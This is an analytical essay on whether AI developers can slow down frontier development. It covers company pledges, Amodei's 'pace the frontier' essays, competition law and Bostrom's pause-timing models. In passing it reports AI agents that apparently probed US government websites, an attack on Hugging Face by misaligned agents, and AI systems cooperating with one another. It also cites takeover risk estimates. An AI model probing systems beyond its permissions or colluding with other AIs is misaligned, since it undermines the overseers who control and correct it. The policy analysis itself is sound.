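A possible objection is that an automated company can still serve its shareholders. It could be as efficient as any competitor and pay out its profits for people to spend, so competition alone would not force it to harm them. This protects people who own shares, as long as they can tell whether the company's AI is still working for them, but it does much less for people who live on wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' assume AI will keep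 improving without interruption while people lose power. If millions of customers lost their incomes, for example, companies might struggle to pay for the next generation of AI.

More competitors probably make this slower danger worse, because a company or country that wants to keep people in charge has more rivals to lose to. A rule that applied to all of them, such as one requiring a person to approve certain decisions, could remove that disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

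## What companies and governments have done about slowing down

AI companies have often promised to hold back, usually with conditions about their rivals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

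If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would have one fewer rival when it most needed time. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to success. Other developers would not have to withdraw, so a leader with nine close rivals would still have eight. In September 2026, Anthropic was ahead and OpenAI was still competing with it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy on which safeguards its riskiest models need, to say that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

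This clause has a reasonable motive, since safeguards on one model do less good when people can get an equally dangerous model without them. But it makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful rival, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them is careless.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The new policy applies the case for a clear leader, and it leaves Anthropic free to continue if it is level with its rivals.

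In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

### The employees' statement and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow AI's acceleration unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

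This request was more modest than the one in 2023, because the employees wanted the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. But the statement carried more weight because many of them would have to carry out a slowdown themselves. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

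OpenAI paused training on its own that month, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

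So a company in a close race can stop for a while without a promise from its rivals. But both halts followed embarrassing incidents, after which carrying on would also have hurt the company. The halts are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, as Bostrom's leader has to do.

### Amodei's first essay

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with the warning. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do.

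Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
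- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators would not slow development by themselves, but without them no company could tell whether another was keeping a promise to slow down.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment research. But he also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China. If that lead is six to nine months, the first two steps cannot provide even one extra year. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from chip controls that lengthened the lead.

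He had worried about this before. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

### The replies

The same day, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). By the next day, the heads of all four leading American AI companies had spoken in favor (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

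The executives could easily agree to "pace the frontier" because the phrase commits nobody to a date or an amount. Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the companies could slow the development of its own models at any time. Competition, profits and the White House all discouraged them from doing so.

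Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the essay, which added to the pressure because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI put off its sale while it continued its safety work, a bigger sacrifice than posting in support. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November.

### What governments agreed to

President Trump rejected slowing down. In late September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead and wanted to give up some of it for safety.

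Trump was still willing to talk to China. He had met President Xi that week, and Condon reported that they agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, after which Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Both governments could do all of this without delaying any AI models.

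The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on November 9, went a little further. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

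These agreements would help people find out sooner that something had gone wrong, but neither assures a developer that its rivals will wait while it finishes its safety work.

### Anthropic's second essay and its own delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei again rejected a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous one. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The last two elements concern speed directly. A company would have to wait before a new model could help build its successors, and it would have to meet safety standards before its models passed certain levels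 of capability.

Anthropic also announced steps it would take without waiting for a law. According to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I Really Wish Google Would Crush Them", 2026), an article from the technology news site InfoQ, Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety measures. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. It had postponed some public releases because its misuse filters were not good enough for stronger models, and had limited its own staff's use of another model during further testing.

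The waiting period is meant to give people time to study each newly finished model before it is used to improve its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let regulators extend the period. Anthropic began with 14 days, during which it can use the new model for safety research but not for research that makes later models more capable.

How much a wait costs depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose it would have doubled the speed. In 14 days without it, researchers do work that would have taken 7 days with it, so the company loses 7 days. More generally, if a model makes research k times as fast, a wait of T days costs T × (1 − 1/k) days:

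| Waiting period | Loss if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The rule sets a company back more when a new model is a bigger advance, which is when people most need time to study it. Even then, it sets the company back by at most 14 days per model. The wait begins only when training ends, so a company could gain some of the benefit early by using an unfinished version, unless the rule forbade that too.

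These steps can influence rivals without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This requires several developers competing for the same staff. It probably works better for spreading the use of evaluators and safety teams than for spreading long delays, since ambitious researchers might prefer a company that is moving faster.

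Amodei admits that leading gives a company more power to raise standards but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad tradeoff. He thinks the standards Anthropic is setting are still far too low, and that it could set an example from second place without pushing everyone toward superintelligence.

### OpenAI's answer and the question of what to measure

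OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended competition as a source of progress and choice and as protection against concentrated power. But they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoQ, their two principles are a ceiling on that relative capability, which would rise as safety methods improved, and a requirement that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross each new threshold.

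Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could become too far beyond human understanding for people to control. They also worried that one company could keep raising its models' capabilities and force more careful companies to follow. Limiting the capabilities of one company's models would not solve the second problem, so they wanted an industry standard.

Setting a common ceiling requires an agreed way to measure models. Eight days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a set of text, so lower is better. By his figures, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. At 0.76 the probability would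 be about 47%.

OpenAI began solving one open mathematical problem after another with a model at about 0.76, even though the improvement looks small. Pachocki fears a similar run of discoveries in the methods for training AI, perhaps as early as 2027. He suggests that companies agree on a value they will not exceed until their monitoring and security reach specified milestones. One milestone might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning for signs of trouble.

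Such a number would let each company see whether the others were holding back. But perplexity mainly measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from later stages, which teach models to reason and carry out tasks, so a company could build a much more capable system while keeping its perplexity constant. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure none had trained on it. And in the 2013 race model, teams that know one another's capabilities often take less care.

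Anthropic's waiting period avoids most of these difficulties, because inspectors can count days without agreeing on how capable a model is. But the period may end before anyone has solved the problem. OpenAI's principle would require a company to wait until its safeguards were adequate, but somebody would have to decide what counts as adequate. Amodei's fifth element also uses thresholds, so the two positions overlap. In December the companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

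### Competition law

A company may legally slow its own work, but an agreement between competitors to slow down is riskier, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have a better motive, but a court might not accept it as a defense.

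Companies can probably share information about dangerous incidents, or publish similar safety standards that each adopted independently, with little legal risk. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain size, or not to release them before a certain date, looks much more like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. His second step therefore depends on support from an administration whose president had refused to slow down.

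This obstacle is greatest when there are only a few companies, which is also when an agreement would be easiest. Three or four companies can negotiate quickly, but if they control most of the market, competition authorities have more reason to be suspicious. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would remove most of the problem, which is one argument for Amodei's turn toward legislation.

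### Whether anyone has slowed down

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between mid-August and late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the researchers ruled out more computing power for training as the explanation and found no shortage of chips or data holding the company back. METR also thought a public risk report Anthropic released in August understated the acceleration.

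METR cautioned that the speedup might apply only to clearly specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's team disagreed about parts of the result, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish. Even so, Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of the period METR examined, and METR found no sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

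The study ended before Anthropic announced its delays, so it cannot show whether they work. If Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks and worked at twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, or 77% more than in an ordinary year. The real delay is milder, because it affects the training of one model while other research continues.

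Companies have not stopped releasing models either. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety requirements, according to InfoQ, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by December. A delay in training takes months to affect what customers can buy, so the timing of Anthropic's next model will be the first real test of a slowdown.

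Spending also shows no sign of a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. Companies can use chips for safety research as well as capabilities research, so large investments do not rule out a slower pace. But they make a long pause more expensive, because a company has to pay for its data centers whether or not it is training a new model.

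The evidence fits a modest change in how the two companies prepare and release models. They have accepted delays of weeks, while research at one of them has doubled in speed. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months that Bostrom's leader needed, and developers can now make much more progress in six months than they could a year ago.

### Restraint, regulatory capture or self-interest

Many people doubt the companies' motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and that Anthropic has treated danger as a form of marketing since it was founded. Karpf also objects to letting the company that is ahead, and about to sell shares, decide how fast everyone should go.

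David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, made the most specific complaint. Amodei had written that his proposals targeted frontier companies and would not burden small ones. Sacks replied that sample legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress covered any model trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and laws in California and New York start at 10^26. According to Sacks, the sample bill also counted later training, so a startup that adapted an open-weight model already at the threshold might have to pay for audits, evaluators and risk assessments. A large company can spread these costs over much more revenue.

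Sacks's complaint is a good argument against the threshold, and lawmakers could meet it by choosing a higher one. But if they set it too high, the law would miss followers, which need less computing power than leaders. If the leader used 10^27 calculations and another company caught up using a tenth as many, a law that began at 10^27 would not cover the second company, which used only 10^26. The complaint is also not an argument against applying the waiting period or the evaluators to the largest companies.

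Other parts of Amodei's proposal fit poorly with regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further than national law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the law. An industry that wanted protection would usually ask for a national law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity if it complied.

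Self-interest is harder to rule out, because it could explain almost anything a company does. A leader benefits if everyone slows down equally, because it stays ahead. A company that is behind benefits if the leader stops. Critics quoted by InfoQ suspected that OpenAI wanted a freeze because it was running out of money. Tighter security against theft reduces the danger from stolen models, but it also protects Anthropic's business. In its policy paper on China, Anthropic wrote that America's main task was to avoid "squandering our advantage". Keeping that advantage is good for American companies whether or not it makes AI safer.

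Steps that require a company to give something up are more useful evidence of its commitment to safety. A company gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown in a post, and a leader gives up little by asking for a law that also binds its rivals. Moving more than 100 researchers away from capabilities and delaying a model by six weeks are real sacrifices, because the leading American companies were only weeks apart in the spring. These steps suggest that Anthropic is willing to give up something for safety, though much less than Amodei says the situation requires.

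A company's concern for safety can also coincide with its self-interest. An agreement that depended on pure motives would not last long, and a company that expects to profit from a common rule has a reason to keep it. But the company may choose the version of the rule that suits it best, which is an argument for having legislators and regulators write the rule, with outside evaluators who do not depend on the company for their pay.

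### How many parties it took

Having only a few leading companies helped in September. Four executives were able to take the same position within a day, without a conference or a treaty. If there had been thirty equal developers, some might have supported it just as quickly, but the others could have kept working near the frontier.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a direction, but two and a half months later they had still not agreed on a measure or a limit. Having few parties made it easy to start talking but did not settle the harder questions of law, measurement and trust. The Paris Call had more signatories and weaker terms, and two of the largest American developers stayed out of it. The theory of agreements would predict that a larger group must accept weaker terms, but one small group and one large one are too few examples to prove it.

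None of the four companies was Chinese, so an American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead, unless the two governments agree on more than sharing information. Two of Amodei's aims are also in tension, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States tightens its controls on chips, remote access to data centers and the copying of models. Those controls might persuade China to negotiate, or they might convince it that talk of safety is a way to keep it behind.

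A newsletter essay, *America First*, suggests that China might not have to join a slowdown at first, because Chinese developers that rely on copying American models would slow down too. The essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models can publicly do. It calls the idea speculative. Part of the idea's appeal is that American companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal research much, which would preserve their lead over China. But Amodei worries mainly about that internal research, in which companies use each model to help build the next, and slower public releases would do little to slow it.

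## Weighing many AI systems against the loss of a pause

A large field of close rivals makes it harder for any of them to pause, but it could also produce many AI systems that keep one another in check. In 2017, Bostrom was fairly sure that a close race would reduce a leader's ability to stop for safety work. He was unsure about the overall effect of having many AI systems, so he suggested that this effect might carry less weight.

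He also considered the political effects. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI, and he found this attractive. It also makes a singleton less likely, and he thought this might be catastrophic because a divided world might be unable to control very destructive technologies. He judged the political effects negative overall if the aim is to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential). He called all these conclusions tentative.

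### Whether an unclear effect should count for less

An effect of unknown direction can still be large. Suppose that losing the option to pause adds 3 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and that having many AI systems raises or lowers the risk by 20 points. If both directions are equally likely, the expected change from having many systems is zero, which leaves only the 3 points from the lost pause. But if there is a 60% chance that having many systems lowers the risk, the average effect is a 4-point reduction, which outweighs the lost pause. The two effects cancel at 57.5%, so even weak evidence about the direction could reverse Bostrom's conclusion.

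The evidence that AI systems share mistakes, and sometimes cooperate with each other, suggests that the benefit of having many systems is fairly small. This evidence supports his conclusion better than uncertainty alone does.

Uncertainty about a large effect is also a reason to study it before choosing. In the example with even odds, people who had to choose now would choose few systems. If they could learn the answer first, they would choose many systems in the half of cases where many systems help, and gain 17 points (20 minus the 3 from the lost pause). Knowing the answer would therefore be worth 8.5 points on average. This favors choices that people can reverse, unlike releasing a model's weights.

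### How long people now alive should want to wait

Bostrom's verdict also depends on the value of a pause, which he did not estimate in 2017. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers a way to calculate it. Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the longest and best lives. He leaves out future generations and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

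Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure aging. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

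People can also wait while safety improves. Let R be the risk of launching now, s the rate at which safety work reduces it, and d₀ and d₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the delay that maximizes life expectancy is:

t = (1/s) × ln(R(s + d₀)/(d₀ − d₁))

If t is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. Some of his results are:

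| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the example with the eight-month delay, the risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, so waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people miss out on a much longer life because of the wait. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress gives people little reason to wait and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

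### Moving fast and then pausing near the end

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of AGI to study and work with. In his main scenarios, safety work then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. With the 5% figure, pauses of different lengths would remove these shares of the risk:

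| Length of pause | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 7% |
| 3.6 months | 30% |
| 6 months | 34% |
| 9 months | 39% |
| 16 months | 48% |
| 6.3 years | 60% |

The first few months of a pause are worth far more than the later years. If AGI were available now, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, about 16 months for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and pausing before full deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and people can speed up its arrival. The best plan would be to get to AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months, because a year of work on the finished system improves safety more than a year of work beforehand.

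These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, even a short pause is very valuable. A six-month pause would reduce a 20% risk of extinction to about 13%, which would save, on average, about 560 million of the people now alive. By comparison, about 31 million people die in an ordinary six months, and superintelligence could not have saved all of them. A leader with a clear lead of nine months could get about four-fifths of the benefit of a 16-month pause, while a leader in a close race, only three weeks ahead, could remove just 7% of the risk.

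Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch sooner when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. A pause is worth much less if the developer has already decided to launch regardless of the test results.

### How the answer changes with other assumptions

With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

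The death rate matters even more. Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5% a year gives a realistic average lifespan, but it overstates deaths in the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to almost 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows that the case for hurrying depends heavily on how the model spreads deaths over time.

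Better medicine would also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom considers a case where the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI is available but before anyone fully deploys it. If AGI were available now and the risk were 50%, this would lengthen the best pause from 16 months to 6.3 years. He doubts medicine would improve so quickly, because clinical trials take time, and thinks AI systems just short of AGI are more likely to make the world more dangerous.

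Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best delay much longer. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of about 19%.

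Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger of some other disaster ending humanity first. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would prevent it, then with the same 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay is about 29 years. The risk at launch is then just under 1%. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, so better safety methods could lead them to launch earlier instead of making everyone safer.

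A company with a clear lead can pause for roughly as long as Bostrom's calculation favors for people now alive. But no company has a lead of 11 years, let alone 29, so someone who gives much weight to future generations needs an agreement or a law to get a long enough pause.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they launch superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it wants superintelligence. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by saying that analyzing the tradeoffs can inform a choice, whoever makes it. That is a fair defense of the analysis, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on its conclusions.

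Many people also want things that life expectancy does not measure. Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, points out that people want their children to live happily and the world to continue. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because older people want their grandchildren to be safe while younger people want their parents to live longer. His argument covers only people already alive. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

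Another participant in the discussion, Habryka, objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter, and that he studied those interests separately because they may be part of a more plausible view. This answers the charge that he ignores future generations, but it also means the short delays in his tables are not his overall recommendation.

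The worst outcome in the model is death, but some outcomes could be worse. One participant feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and then use it to dominate everyone else forever. Technical safety work during a pause would not prevent that.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. It might exempt the military and push research there, or last so long that it became a permanent ban. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A single dominant developer or a powerful international body might keep putting off the launch, while competition would probably prevent endless delay. His 2017 verdict did not include this advantage of having rivals, although the advantage requires only that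 they catch up eventually.

### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation can illustrate how these considerations fit together. It uses example values, not estimates, to compare a single leader, which has time to pause, with a group of close rivals, none of which can pause.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Risk of losing control of AI if nobody pauses | 0.2 |
| q | Share of that risk that a late pause would remove | 0.5 |
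| u | Chance that a single leader uses its lead to pause | 0.6 or 0.3 |
| m | Share of the risk that rival AI systems would contain | 0.1 |
| k | Extra risk that one group seizes power when there is a single leader | 0.05 |
| w | How bad such a seizure is compared with losing control | 0.5 |

With a single leader, the expected harm is p(1 − qu) + wk. The first term is the risk of losing control that remains after a possible pause, and the second is the danger from the leader itself. With many rivals, the expected harm is p(1 − m). The single leader is therefore better when:

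p(qu − m) > wk

If the leader has a 60% chance of pausing, the left side is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.04. The right side is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, so the single leader is better. If that chance is 30%, the left side falls to 0.01 and many rivals are better. The two sides are equal at 45%.

A leader might use its lead to build products or get further ahead, so u could easily be below 45%. Even the responsible company imagined in the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* starts with a bias toward proceeding. The calculation also treats u and k as separate, but the same kind of leader may be both unlikely to pause and likely to abuse its power.

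Greenblatt's estimates, as listed in a table by Charbel Raphael, provide a rough check. They put the risk of an AI takeover at 20% if a leading company uses its lead for safety, 45% if it gives safety little support, and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. The table gives these situations probabilities of 25%, 45% and 15%, respectively. The remaining 15% covers action by the US government and international cooperation.

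Leaving out that 15%, the company uses its lead in 25 of 85 cases, so u is about 0.29. The average risk in the other two situations, p, is about 53%, and using the lead removes about 62% of it. With the other example values unchanged, the left side is about 0.04, so a single leader is the better option even though it will probably not pause. This is because the danger is greater, and pausing has a larger benefit, than in the first example.

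But Greenblatt's plans differ in effort and skill as well as in time, so 62% is probably too high for the pause alone. If q were 39%, as in Bostrom's scenario for nine months, the left side would fall below 0.01 and having many rivals would be the better option. The estimates also describe companies with rivals less than a year behind, so they are only a rough guide to a leader with no close rivals.

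### Adding a race and a possible agreement

The calculation so far assumes that rivals are as careful as a single leader that doesn't pause. If racing makes them less careful, p is higher with many rivals. Suppose it rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The expected harm with many rivals is then 0.22 × 0.9, or 0.198, and the single leader is slightly better even with only a 30% chance of pausing. At that chance, an increase in p of less than 2 percentage points is enough to make the single leader the better option. Extra teams usually added much more than that in the 2013 race model.

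Rivals might also agree to pause together. If they have a chance a of doing so, and a joint pause removes the same share of the risk as a leader's pause, the expected harm with many rivals is multiplied by (1 − aq). The results are:

| Situation | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Single leader, 60% chance of pausing | 0.165 |
| Single leader, 30% chance of pausing | 0.195 |
| Many rivals, no racing penalty or agreement | 0.180 |
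| Many rivals, 2-point racing penalty | 0.198 |
| Many rivals, no racing penalty, one-in-three chance of agreement | 0.150 |
| Many rivals, 2-point racing penalty, one-in-three chance of agreement | 0.165 |

Without a racing penalty, many rivals are as good as a leader that has a 60% chance of pausing if their chance of agreement is one in six, but the 2-point penalty raises the required chance to one in three. Greenblatt estimates only a 5% chance of strong international cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its proposed treaty as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. An agreement between a few companies might be more likely, but it would probably give them less time.

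Having more developers can make a pause harder or easier to reach. It is harder to get ten rivals to agree than two, but a leader that expects to win may have no interest in an agreement. If an agreement succeeds, people may not have to choose between a pause and having many developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. The additional developers would do less harm if they joined after the limits were in force and inspectors could check compliance.

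AI would still change people's lives during such a slowdown. The plan's scenario has only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. If weaker AI also brought better medicine, people now alive would lose less by waiting for superintelligence than they do in Bostrom's simplest model. But a pause on superintelligence would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

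### Where values decide

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about w, which measures how bad rule by a small group is compared with losing control of AI. In the example where the leader has a 60% chance of pausing, a single leader is better if w is below 0.8. When that chance is 30%, w has to be below 0.2. Someone who thinks almost any human ruler is far better than extinction, as Alexander did in 2015, could favor a single leader even in the 30% case. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction or worse would set w at 1 or higher and prefer many rivals in both cases.

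Concern for future generations makes a longer pause worthwhile, which favors a leader or an agreement over an open race. But it can also raise w, because a tyranny that never ended would harm everyone born under it. Someone who counts only the lifespans of people now alive may find a single ruler less frightening, since those people might survive under a dictator who gave them good medical care.

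What people want to preserve also matters. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the usual argument that preventing extinction is worth far more than the medical progress lost to a delay, and questions whether utilitarianism alone supports it. For a utilitarian who counts happiness wherever it occurs, the badness of extinction would depend partly on whether the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives. Someone who cares about human beings in particular would consider extinction a disaster either way.

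Even people who care only about those now alive may disagree about timing. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who would lose less by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. Requiring majority consent could lengthen it, if Häggström is right about what most people would accept.
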